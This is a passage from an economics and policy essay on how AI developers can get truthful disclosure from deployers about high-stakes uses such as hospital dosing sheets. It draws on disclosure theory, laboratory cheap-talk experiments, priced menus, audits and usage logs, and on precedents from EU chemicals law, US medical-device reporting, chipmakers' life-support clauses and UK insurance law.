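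A developer's refusal can hurt a deployer without harming society. If the model is too unreliable for dosing instructions and no affordable safeguard would fix it, the hospital loses but its patients are better off. If the use is worth having, refusal is a loss to society, $4,000 a year in the example. Developers may refuse too often, because a competitive price gives them almost none of the benefit of a useful application, while a disaster could cost them a great deal.

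A developer could make customers less afraid of refusal by publishing the uses it will not serve, so that they know whether they would be refused before they disclose. It could also promise long notice before it cuts a customer off, unless patients are in immediate danger. But a firm that expects its use to be on the list will still say nothing, and it may be the firm the developer most needs to hear from.

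Companies such as Palantir and Nvidia, which limited their use of Claude over data worries, have a different reason to keep quiet. If the bank tells the developer how its hiring tool works, the developer could build the same method into a product for other banks. Part of the bank's loss may be offset by gains to its rivals and their applicants from a better tool. The cost to society comes later, when banks invest less in methods they expect others to copy. Preparing the answer safely adds to that cost if only specially trained or cleared staff may handle the material.

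A confidentiality clause reduces the risk that a developer will copy what a bank discloses, although the bank may struggle to prove that the developer's new product came from its answers. Asking for less information works better, because the developer can decide what to test without seeing the bank's formula.

Regulators and injured patients may also use the hospital's answers as evidence against it. Compensation that a patient wins this way only moves money from the hospital to the patient, but the extra lawyers' fees are a cost to society overall. Society is also harmed if the hospital avoids the question by keeping no record of its own checks, because then its managers can't see the problem either.

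Lawmakers could bar patients and regulators from using the answers a hospital gives the developer against the hospital. If the hospital would otherwise have said nothing, this would not deprive patients of any evidence. The protection would have to be limited to the answers themselves. If it also covered the pharmacy's own records, a hospital could keep an embarrassing fact out of court by mentioning it to the developer.

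### When silence is worth protecting

Some disclosure costs exist because the information was expensive to get. In *The Value of Silence*, Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues (2025) study a seller who does not know whether an object is ordinary or a "gem", such as an antique at a house sale. Most buyers cannot tell either, but a few experts can pay to find out. Their search can benefit society because only an expert who has identified a gem can put it to its best use.

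The law can require buyers to disclose what they know or let them keep quiet, and the parties can contract around either rule at some cost. Neither rule allows lying, and the model assumes penalties large enough to prevent it. If buyers may keep quiet, an expert who finds that the object is ordinary pays the cost of saying so and gets a lower price. An expert who finds that it is valuable stays silent, and the seller can't distinguish that expert from a buyer who knows nothing, so the expert makes a profit that rewards the search. If buyers must disclose, anyone who asks to be excused reveals that they have found something valuable, so the seller raises the price and the reward disappears.

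Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues find that allowing silence leads to more searching and more trade, and generally leaves society better off. It works best when opting out is moderately costly. If opting out costs too much, nobody with an ordinary object will say so, and if it costs nothing, the choice of default makes no difference. However, experts may spend too much on searching, because part of their profit comes at the seller's expense, and a duty to disclose does better in some situations.

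A hospital that spends a year learning how to make an AI model catch dangerous drug combinations resembles the expert. If it had to explain the method, the developer could charge more or sell the method to every other hospital, and the next hospital would have less reason to experiment. But the theoretical model leaves out harm to anyone outside the sale, so the argument justifies keeping private what the hospital knows about the method's value, but not how many patients depend on the results or who checks them.

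A developer could ask about the patients and the checks without asking about the method. This is easy for dosing sheets, a use any hospital might think of. It is harder when the use itself is the discovery, because a hospital that says 3,000 patients a month rely on the model to catch drug combinations also tells the developer that the idea works.

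## Can a disclosure that nobody can check be believed?

When a hospital discloses how it uses a model, the developer still has to decide whether to believe it. The calculations so far have mostly left out the possibility that a deployer lies. A hospital that uses the model for patient care could say the model only writes newsletters, and an advertising firm could claim that lives depend on its use. The developer usually can't check either statement. How much it should believe depends on whether deployers can prove what they say and on what they gain or lose by saying it.

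### When deployers can keep quiet but cannot lie

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes, which can hold up to 100. He can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. If he says a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if he has no competitors.

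Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hold back data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

Deployers' silence could unravel in the same way. Suppose a developer covers all its customers' losses from failures and serves four groups of 25 deployers. A failure costs each deployer $1,000 in the first group, $2,500 in the second, $3,000 in the third and $3,500 in the fourth. If each deployer has a 10 percent chance of failure a year, the developer expects to pay it $100, $250, $300 or $350 a year, depending on its group. If the developer can't tell the groups apart, it charges every deployer the average, $250.

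Deployers in the first group will prove how little they have at stake and pay $100. The average for everyone still silent is then $300, so the second group also offers proof and pays $250. The price for silent deployers rises to $325, so the third group offers proof and pays $300. The developer now knows that any silent deployer belongs to the fourth group.

In the running example of 90 advertising firms and ten hospitals, a developer with full liability charges everyone $290. A firm that could prove its low stakes would pay $100. Once all 90 had proved this, the developer would know that the other ten customers were hospitals, even though no hospital had disclosed anything. It could then charge each hospital $1,000 and take extra care with it.

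Milgrom's result requires the buyer to notice when the salesman holds something back, which a developer would find difficult. An advertising firm can show the developer its slogans, but it can't easily show that nobody there uses the same account for something riskier. A hospital can prove that it does high-stakes work by producing one instruction sheet. Unravelling is therefore more likely when deployers want to show that their stakes are high, for example to get extra care, than when they want to show that their stakes are low.

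### Why some deployers would still stay silent

Proving a claim may cost more than it is worth. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) considers managers who can release news about their company only at a cost, for instance because the news would help competitors. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or fairly good news that doesn't justify the cost, so they don't assume the worst.

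Suppose proof costs each deployer in the four groups $100. Deployers in the first group still offer it, because each spends $200 in total, which is less than the $250 it would pay by staying silent. The price for silent deployers then rises to $300. A deployer in the second group would spend $350 in total if it offered proof, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. The developer charges the remaining 75 deployers the same price, although their stakes differ.

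Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can also stop when investors aren't sure whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news, as the firms with dangerous products were in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

A deployer may not know its own stakes. A hospital group may have no idea which wards paste prescriptions into a chat window, and an advertising firm may never have asked what its staff do with the model. Suppose 20 of the 90 advertising firms can't prove their stakes are low because they have never checked. The developer then faces 30 silent customers, of which ten are hospitals. Without extra care, it expects to pay them an average of $733 each. Taking extra care with all 30 would bring the average cost to $747, so it takes extra care with none.

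A hospital that discloses its use pays $1,000, so it saves $267 by staying silent, as the firms do. The ten hospitals then miss the extra care that would have saved $1,000 a year at each hospital. If the developer assumed that every silent customer was a hospital, it would overcharge 20 firms that had no high-stakes use to disclose.

### When nothing can be proved

Most of what a deployer writes on a sign-up form is cheap talk, meaning a statement that is free to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of theory and experiments, traces the standard analysis to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In this model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if the receiver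 knew the fact.

Suppose a deployer's stakes are a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants to match its care to that number. Care is free to the deployer, which wants a level 1/8 above its stakes. If the developer believed exact figures, deployers would overstate their stakes by 1/8. If it subtracted 1/8 to correct for this, deployers would add more, so it can't trust any exact figure.

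A vaguer answer can still be honest. Suppose deployers with stakes below one-quarter say "low" and the rest say "high". The developer responds with each group's average stakes, one-eighth for "low" and five-eighths for "high". A deployer with stakes of one-quarter wants a response of three-eighths, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the answers. Deployers with lower stakes prefer the response to "low", and those with higher stakes prefer the response to "high", so nobody gains by lying.

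In this version of the model, the dividing point is one-half minus twice the amount by which the deployer wants to exceed its stakes. If that amount is one-quarter or more, there is no dividing point and the developer learns nothing. The developer can therefore believe a statement it cannot check to the extent that the two sides want the same thing.

The model always allows another outcome, which economists call babbling. If the developer ignores the answers, deployers have no reason to write them carefully, and careless answers are not worth reading. Anthropic's form on Amazon's Bedrock service could easily end up this way, because Amazon grants access before anyone could read the answers.

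### Which way a deployer would lie

A deployer may have reason to exaggerate its stakes or to play them down, depending on what the developer does with the answer. Suppose the developer gives extra care at no extra charge to anyone who claims high stakes, and spreads the cost over all its customers. All 90 advertising firms make the claim, because they want fewer failures and pay the same either way. Extra care costs $600 per firm and saves only $80, so the developer wastes $46,800 a year, and the price for every customer rises from $190 to $658.

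Now suppose that the developer refuses to serve anyone with high stakes. The hospitals will falsely say that they are ordinary customers, and the firms will truthfully say the same. The developer receives 100 identical answers, so it unknowingly goes on serving the hospitals, and none of them gets extra care.

Charging high-stakes customers more can have the same effect as refusing them if the hospital doesn't bear the loss. Under the earlier cap, a hospital that claims to be an ordinary customer pays $100 a year and one that tells the truth pays $1,000. If patients bear everything above the cap, the hospital saves $900 a year by lying.

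If the developer does nothing with the answers, deployers have little reason to lie, though they may answer carelessly. So a developer can't judge how honestly deployers will answer a future questionnaire by how honestly they answer the current one. Answers to Anthropic's Bedrock form may be fairly accurate today because they rarely affect anything. If Anthropic began to base prices on them, hospitals would have a reason to describe their work as document drafting.

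The same customer can also make its use look both more important and less risky. To get through a program that loosens safeguards, a hospital would emphasise how important its work is and how closely its staff check the results. The claim about importance may be true, because the developer can easily find out that the applicant is a hospital, but the claim about checking deserves more doubt, because every applicant would make it.

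### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to play the roles of sender and receiver. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver earned more for guessing the number accurately, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. In theory, receivers should take silence to mean 1, so senders should report any higher number, and a sender with a 1 should earn the same either way.

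Senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. On average, they correctly predicted how receivers would react, and many receivers were too trusting when a sender reported nothing, unless they received repeated feedback. A developer gets very little such feedback, because the ten hospitals have about one failure a year between them, and the developer may never learn that a customer who disclosed nothing was responsible.

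In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested cheap talk on students, most of them undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who could send any message about it, true or false. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most if the receiver chose a number higher by an amount that Cai and Wang varied. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

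Theory predicts that senders tell the truth and receivers believe them when the gap is 0.5. When the gap is 4, it predicts that messages carry no information and receivers always choose 5. The table gives the correlations that Cai and Wang found, with the predicted values in brackets. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Gap between what sender and receiver want | Secret number and message | Message and receiver's choice | Secret number and receiver's choice |
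|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.916 (1) | 0.965 (1) | 0.876 (1) |
| 1.2 | 0.896 (0.750) | 0.924 (0.866) | 0.830 (0.866) |
| 2 | 0.734 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.707) | 0.618 (0.707) |
| 4 | 0.391 (0) | 0.542 (0) | 0.207 (0) |

Messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But even when the theory predicted that messages would be uninformative, senders revealed some of the truth and receivers relied on what they heard. When the message was "5", for example, the secret number was 1 in about 44 percent of cases and averaged 3.25. A receiver who understood this could have made a better guess than 5.

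Receivers didn't profit from the extra honesty, because they trusted the messages too much. With a gap of 4, they earned an average of 65.84 points, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected to earn 71.59. Senders earned an average of 36.89 points, more than the 29.46 predicted by theory. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds. A developer that partly believes its customers could similarly do worse than one that ignores their answers, because it would be less careful with hospitals that claimed to be ordinary.

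Buyers were also too trusting in a laboratory market run by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, which Blume and colleagues describe. Sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high, and could say anything about it. The number of sales rose, mainly because buyers believed inflated claims and often paid more than the asset was worth.

Other experiments suggest that this result is not specific to one design. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty among Taiwanese subjects, although behaviour came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three possible states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether people would behave differently if they could write messages in their own words, which is closer to filling in the description box on a sign-up form. Both the exaggeration and the excess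 honesty persisted.

The reason subjects are so honest matters for predicting what companies will do. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish a preference for telling the truth from a failure to think strategically. Cai and Wang could classify about 75 percent of their subjects by how many steps ahead they reasoned. Some senders always told the truth, some named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and some receivers subtracted the sender's bias. A hospital's lawyers would probably reason further ahead than students earning $10 to $32 a session, and staff filling in a form for their department would feel less guilt than a person who lies to a partner. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how honest a deployer would be when the answer affects its price.

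People also respond to rules against lying. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* compares senders who could stay silent but not lie with senders who could say anything. Some senders had to follow a reporting plan they had chosen in advance. In Frechette (2017), a presentation of the experiment, senders were more informative and receivers more receptive when the information was verifiable. The theory had not predicted this kind of gap, so verifiable statements may be worth more in practice than the theory implies.

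Even true and complete information can go partly unused. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand a decision to an AI system they picked from ten, some of them poor. Telling participants how accurate each system was improved their choices enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor systems. But a group that saw every quality measure still handed over only about 58 percent of its decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and earned about 20 percent less than it would have by handing over all of them. The information in this experiment went from the seller of AI to its user, but a developer's staff could also underuse what a hospital tells them.

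If people do prefer honesty, a developer could use a survey method called randomized response, which Blume and colleagues describe in a study of employee theft. Each employee rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a six and otherwise answers truthfully, so a "yes" is no longer an admission. If all 100 customers in the running example answered a question about high stakes this way, the ten hospitals would say "yes" and so would about 15 of the 90 firms. The developer could estimate from the 25 "yes" answers that ten customers are hospitals, but each customer who said "yes" would have only a 40 percent chance of being one.

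The developer would learn whether there were enough high-stakes customers to justify extra care for everyone (35 in the earlier example), but not which customers they were. The method protects honest customers, but a hospital could still lie by ignoring the instructions and saying "no".

### Letting customers choose from a priced menu

The developer can use what economists call screening and offer the two accounts described earlier, a $100 one with a low cap and a $1,000 one with extra care and full cover. Advertising firms would choose the first, and hospitals that bear their own losses would choose the second, so the developer wouldn't have to believe or check what they say.

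Parcel carriers use a similar menu. UPS and FedEx normally limit their liability for a lost parcel in the United States to $100 unless the sender declares a higher value and pays for it. A sender who declares too much wastes money, because the carrier pays no more than the actual loss, while one who declares too little bears part of the loss. The carrier can use the declared value to set its price and decide how to handle the parcel without opening it.

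For customers with mid-sized losses, pricing by declared value also works better than offering two accounts. Extra care is worthwhile for any deployer that would lose more than $7,500 in a failure. But a deployer that would lose $9,000 expects to pay $900 on the cheap account, including losses above the cap, so it won't pay $1,000 for the account with extra care. If the developer instead charged $600 for extra care plus 2 percent of the declared loss, this deployer would pay $780 for it. A hospital that declared a $20,000 loss would still pay $1,000.

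The menu shows that a customer has a lot to lose, but not how the customer uses the model. The developer still has to ask which drugs the instruction sheets cover before it can test them. The developer can trust this answer more, because a hospital that has paid for a test wants the test to fit its work. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the two sides now want nearly the same thing. Their interests would still differ in some cases. For example, if hospitals with careful pharmacists paid less, every hospital would claim to have them.

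A hospital that bears only a small part of its patients' losses will still choose the $100 account, as the previous section's figures showed. Grossman's analysis of warranties suggests a partial remedy. A car maker can't easily prove that it builds its cars well, but it can promise to pay if a car breaks down, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. A developer could similarly offer the $100 account only to customers that promise to reimburse it for any injury claim above $1,000. An advertising firm would sign because it expects no such claim. If patients would otherwise collect their losses from the developer, signing would cost a hospital an average of $1,900 a year, so it would choose the $1,000 account.

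The promise is credible only to the extent that the customer can pay. The clinic described earlier, which has only $5,000, would sign too, because it could never pay more than that.

### Checking after a failure

In 1979, Robert Townsend studied how two parties should write a contract when only one can see how a venture turned out and the other has to pay to check. In his model, the best contract often has the first party make a fixed payment, and the other checks only if the first says it can't pay. Checking everyone would be wasteful, so the parties agree in advance which statements will trigger a check. For a developer, a failure is a natural trigger. The developer could wait until something went wrong before investigating customers that had claimed to be ordinary.

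This deters lies only if a customer caught lying loses something. The hospital that claims to be ordinary saves $900 a year, because patients bear the losses above the cap. Its chance of a failure is 10 percent a year. If investigators trace only half of the resulting injuries to an instruction sheet, the hospital has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year. The penalty would have to be at least $18,000 to cancel the gain, since 5 percent of $18,000 is $900.

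| Chance of failure each year | Share of lies exposed after a failure | Smallest penalty that cancels a $900 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | All | $9,000 |
| 10 percent | Half | $18,000 |
| 10 percent | One in ten | $90,000 |
| 1 percent | Half | $180,000 |

The last row is the most troubling for high-stakes uses because some of the worst failures are rare, so a customer could lie for decades before anything prompted the developer to look. Lies are also least likely to be exposed at hospitals that keep poor records, which are often the hospitals that need the most attention.

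Many deployers couldn't pay such a penalty. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the clinic with $5,000 would lose an average of $250 a year, so it would still gain $650 by lying. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to compensate, and a developer would struggle to show that a false answer had cost it $18,000. Insurers can often cancel cover for a false answer, which is a simpler sanction, but it would do little to deter a hospital whose cover was only $1,000.

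The wording of the developer's question matters because courts are harsher on deliberate lies and can award damages beyond the victim's loss. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues note that buyers in American law can usually keep quiet about what they know. But cases since *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 dispute over a tobacco sale, suggest that silence in reply to a direct question can count as a false statement. The other party may then be able to cancel the contract and claim damages.

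A question also has to be specific enough for someone to check the answer later. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody can say what "best" means. A hospital that is given a box to describe its intended use can be similarly vague. If the developer instead asks "Does a pharmacist read every sheet before a patient receives it?", it can later compare the answer with the facts.

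The developer could also check some customers at random, without waiting for a failure. To deter a clinic that can lose only $5,000, the developer would have to catch 18 percent of liars each year. If audits always revealed the truth, it would need to audit about 16 of the 90 customers that say they are ordinary. Identifying ten such clinics would save $10,000 a year through extra care, so the audits would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about $600. That might cover a video call and a look at some records, but not a visit.

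If audits deter every liar, auditors will find no lies, and the developer will be tempted to stop paying for audits. Customers who expect the audits to stop will start lying again, so the developer has to commit to continuing them, for instance by paying an outside auditor for a fixed number of checks each year.

### Using logs as proof

Records could let a developer check some claims that it would otherwise have to take on trust. A log of requests can show that an account produced 3,000 medication sheets last month, and the standing instructions sent with each request may specify that the sheets go to patients. A developer that keeps the traffic can look at these records itself, although it may have promised not to. Under Anthropic's newer privacy scheme, the customer stores the data and could choose to show part of it.

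The model's logs don't record what happens to a sheet after the model produces it. Hospital software can, if it requires a pharmacist to approve each sheet and records the pharmacist's name and the time. If the developer charged less for well-checked work, a hospital with a good record would have a reason to share it. Hospitals with fairly good records would follow, and the developer could then treat any hospital that shared nothing as one where nobody checks. Grossman and Milgrom described this kind of unravelling.

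Some hospitals would still not disclose their records, for the reasons Verrecchia and Dye gave. Removing patients' names costs money, and a hospital whose software never recorded approvals has nothing to show, even if its pharmacists are careful. Hospitals with poor records could then claim to have none. A developer could prevent this by offering the lower price only to hospitals that keep an approval log, which would also give hospitals without one a reason to start keeping one.

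Hospitals could also choose which records to show. One with an excellent children's ward and a careless surgical ward could send only the children's records and call them typical. The developer should therefore pick the dates and wards itself, and compare the number of approvals with the number of sheets the model produced. Someone could still alter a log that the hospital alone controls, so a copy held by the software vendor or the cloud company would be better evidence.

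A log would still not show how much attention the pharmacist paid. If a pharmacist approved 200 sheets in ten minutes, the log would contain 200 valid approvals, and only the time stamps would suggest that nobody had read the sheets.

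## How have suppliers and insurers in other fields learned about dangerous uses?

An approval log can back up what a hospital says about its pharmacists, but the hospital has to come forward first. Suppliers of chemicals, medical devices and computer chips have for decades sold products for dangerous uses without seeing what their customers do with them. Insurers set prices for risks that their policyholders understand far better. In some of these fields, inspectors have measured how often customers disclose their uses.

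### Chemicals: tell the supplier or do the assessment

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a hazardous substance a year must work out how people can use it safely. It sends its customers "exposure scenarios" describing the conditions it has assessed for each use, such as how much ventilation a workshop needs. These may not cover what a customer actually does, for example if a furniture maker heats a solvent that the supplier assumed everyone would use cold.

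Article 37 allows the furniture maker to describe the use to the supplier in writing, in enough detail for the supplier to assess it. The supplier must cover the use or, if it considers the use unsafe, explain why in writing. A company that wants to keep its use confidential can do its own safety assessment instead, according to HSA's *Downstream Users*, guidance from Ireland's chemicals regulator. It must then notify ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency. The notice names the company and its supplier and gives a brief general description of the use, according to REACH Online's *Article 38*.

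Under these rules, staying silent burdens the customer even when other people would suffer the harm. In the running example, a hospital whose patients bear most of the loss saves money by not disclosing its use. If it had to pay for its own test of the model whenever it didn't disclose, it might prefer to disclose and let the developer do the testing. The rules also make disclosure less risky for the customer, because a supplier that won't cover a use may still sell the substance, and the customer can still do its own assessment.

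The European Chemicals Agency's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) describes visits that inspectors from 29 European countries made to 898 companies in 2017. It found that 43 percent of the companies that mix or resell chemicals had come across a use that their supplier's documents did not cover. Most of them did not tell the supplier, although nearly all the companies that found faults in the supplier's safety advice reported them.

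| What the company knew | Companies that answered | Share that did not tell the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A use that the supplier's documents did not cover | 110 | 70 percent |
| Safety measures that were unsuitable or unnecessary | 45 | 2 percent |
| Other information missing from the safety data sheet | 35 | 9 percent |

REACH requires customers to correct the supplier's advice but lets them choose whether to describe their own use, and describing it reveals more about their business. Two of the groups are small, and companies may have made themselves look good to an inspector. ECHA also warns that its sample may not represent the market. Even so, a gap between 70 percent and 2 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

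About 36 of the end users the inspectors visited were using a substance outside the conditions their supplier had described. Only one of them had done its own assessment for that reason, though some of the others may have been exempt because they used less than a tonne a year.

ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 notices from 422 companies between May 2011 and December 2018. Companies cited confidentiality in only 44 of them and the burden of communicating with suppliers in 183. In 1,076 cases the company said it had told its supplier about the use and the supplier still hadn't covered it. These figures leave out customers whose suppliers did cover the use, so they don't show how often telling a supplier fails. But 44 confidential uses in more than seven years, across the whole European chemicals market, suggests that many companies that wanted to keep a use confidential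 skipped the assessment.

Customers had little to fear from inspectors, who answered most of the breaches they found in 2017 with spoken or written advice, issued 28 fines and started no prosecutions. Customers also have a reason to doubt that telling the supplier would help. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) cites Dutch surveys in which between a quarter and a half of companies had missing or outdated safety data sheets, and inspectors in 2017 complained that exposure scenarios were too vague to use. Otten, Marquart and colleagues interviewed Dutch companies for *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments* (2022), a study for the chemical industry's research programme, and found that customers gave suppliers feedback irregularly and without an organised method. They recommend that suppliers ask for it.

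A separate REACH duty has had a similar result. It requires companies that use some of the most dangerous chemicals under their supplier's official authorisation to notify ECHA. The agency expected about 3,000 notices in 2024 and received 766, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Publishes 2024 Annual Work Report*.

Trade associations have partly got around companies' reluctance to disclose their uses by publishing "use maps", which describe how companies in their industry typically use chemicals. Suppliers can then assess those uses without any company revealing its own. A hospital association could similarly tell AI developers how hospitals typically use models for dosing instructions. A developer would then know what to test, though not which accounts needed extra care.

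A rule like Article 37 could work for AI if inspectors enforced the duty to do an assessment, so that a hospital that didn't disclose its use had to pay for a test. The EU's AI Act already comes close, since a company that uses a system for a high-risk purpose the provider excluded must take over the provider's duties. But the rule would probably fail because models change. A solvent's properties stay the same, so the furniture maker can rely on one assessment, while the hospital would have to repeat its test whenever the developer replaced the model.

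### Medical devices: a duty to report harm

American hospitals have had to report harm from medical devices since Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Under 21 CFR Part 803, which implements the act, a hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a death must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device.

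Before the act, hospitals reported device problems voluntarily. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed hospitals and found that they had reported only 693 of 1,176 device problems to anyone outside the hospital. They had reported fewer than half of the problems that injured a patient. Fewer than 1 percent of all the problems reached the FDA.

A hospital gains little by reporting a device failure, since the report takes staff time and may show that a nurse used the device wrongly. Congress tried to reduce the legal risk by barring patients from using a hospital's report in a lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false. Lawmakers could offer hospitals similar protection for the answers they give an AI developer, so it matters how well this one has worked.

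GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) examined the law's first years. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 reports a year, but between 1992 and 1995 the FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities. The law did not require at least 57 percent of those reports. These facilities reported 978 deaths to the FDA in that period, while manufacturers reported 5,976.

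The difference of about 5,000 somewhat overstates the hospitals' failures, because manufacturers had to report a death even if they believed their device had not caused it. It also counts only reports that reached the FDA. According to the FDA, manufacturers mostly heard about such events from health care facilities, so many hospitals probably told the manufacturer but not the FDA. That is more encouraging than the difference alone for a developer hoping to learn about failures, but representatives of the electrical manufacturers told GAO that the hospitals' reports were generally late and incomplete.

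Part of the shortfall arose because facilities didn't know the rules. In a 1993 survey in three states, only 46 percent of 468 facilities knew about the reporting rules. Among 119 facilities whose written procedures the FDA reviewed, nine had procedures that matched its guidance. FDA officials and medical representatives also said that staff feared liability, particularly when a user's error might be to blame. The legal protection covered the report but not the facts in it, and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to argue that the hospital misused the device.

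Later checks found much the same problem. In 2007 hospitals and nursing homes sent the FDA 39 percent of their death and injury reports late, according to HealthLeaders. At least 526 facilities should have filed annual summaries for 2006, but the FDA could produce only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. In 2016 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after two kinds of surgical instrument spread cancer and infections. The head of its device division concluded that there was "limited to no reporting to FDA or to the manufacturers" and that the problem was nationwide, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Medical institutions supply about 0.5 percent of the reports in the FDA's device database, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*.

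Hospitals also can't report harm they haven't noticed. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed patient harm of all kinds, not only harm from devices. Its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* shows that the hospitals' own systems missed half the cases the reviewers found. The hospitals reported five of the 15 cases that they had recorded and were required to report externally, according to its *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the others.

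Reporting rose sharply when the FDA built a network called MedSun, with more than 350 facilities, most of them hospitals, and sent participants information about the problems they reported. According to GAO, the FDA had previously received 0.045 reports per hospital, while MedSun hospitals sent about 7.5 each a year. Over 90 percent of participants said that taking part had made their facility safer. Hospitals that join a reporting network are probably more willing to report than most, and they may report minor events that the law doesn't cover, so the whole increase can't be attributed to feedback. Still, the result is consistent with *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, which lists the belief that reports achieve nothing among the barriers to reporting.

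Developers could get similar reports about AI if they answered each one with something useful to the hospital, such as a list of drugs the model handles badly. The most likely obstacle is that AI errors are harder to notice and trace than device failures. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped and read the manufacturer's name on the case, but an AI-written instruction sheet with an error goes home with the patient and doesn't name the model. Legal duties to report AI incidents, like those in the EU's AI Act, face the same obstacle.

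### Electronic components: approval for life support

Chipmakers rely on contract terms. For decades, National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments bought in 2011, printed a "life support policy" in its data sheets. Customers needed written approval from National's president and general counsel to use its chips as critical components in life support equipment. The policy covered surgical implants and devices that support or sustain life, if a failure was likely to cause significant injury. Texas Instruments has similarly required its own officers and the customer's to sign a special agreement before the customer uses its parts where a failure could kill.

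To follow such a policy, a manufacturer of breathing machines has to tell the chipmaker what it is building and that the machine depends on the chip. Unlike Anthropic's Bedrock form, the policy requires the customer to consider what happens if the product fails, and the question goes to the engineers, who know the answer.

But the manufacturer can usually buy the same chip from a distributor's online catalogue without answering any questions. Only a cautious or very large buyer has much reason to ask the chipmaker for approval. The request may take weeks and end in a refusal, and a buyer that doesn't ask gives up only a small claim against the chipmaker, because standard terms of sale already limit the chipmaker's liability.

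Other parts of the terms suggest that chipmakers mainly want protection from lawsuits. Texas Instruments has had buyers confirm that they have the safety expertise their products require, and promise to cover its costs if a safety-critical use leads to a claim. These promises help the chipmaker whether or not anyone asks for approval. The argument that the approval clause also serves mainly as legal protection rests on incentives, because chipmakers do not seem to publish how many approvals they grant and there is no public audit of how many customers ignore the rule. The Teflon implant case is consistent with that argument, since DuPont warned its customer and kept selling.

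Chipmakers learn more from the products customers choose. Companies that supply carmakers often pay extra for chips that have passed AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for automotive parts, so the chipmaker can tell from the order roughly where the chip is going. Manufacturers of long-lived equipment also want a warning before a chipmaker alters or discontinues a part, so they have a reason to join its notification list.

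An approval clause could therefore help an AI developer learn about dangerous uses if approval brought a benefit that ordinary accounts lack, such as a version tested on medical text or a warning before the model changes. But a hospital ward can start using an existing AI account for dosing instructions in an afternoon, and nobody on the ward has reason to read the clause. An engineer, by contrast, chooses a chip for a breathing machine once, long before the first patient uses it, and records the choice in the drawings.

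### Insurance: a false answer can cost the cover

Insurers have the strongest legal tools for getting truthful disclosure. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business applying for insurance to make a "fair presentation" of the risk. The business must disclose every circumstance that would influence a prudent insurer, or at least enough to prompt the insurer to ask questions. The duty covers what senior managers and insurance staff know and what a reasonable search would have revealed, so a company cannot protect itself by not looking. In most American states, by contrast, an applicant mainly has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully.

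Under older British law, an insurer could cancel the whole contract over an innocent omission. The Insurance Act 2015 made the remedy depend on the applicant's fault. If the applicant lied deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the applicant made an honest mistake and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer pays a proportion of the claim.

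Suppose an insurer covers the hospital in the running example for its whole $20,000 loss. With a 10 percent chance of failure, a fair premium is $2,000 a year for the hospital and $100 for an advertising firm. If the hospital carelessly presents itself as an ordinary customer and pays $100, it has paid 5 percent of the right premium, so it collects 5 percent of its loss. That is $1,000, the same amount it would have received from a developer under the $1,000 cap.

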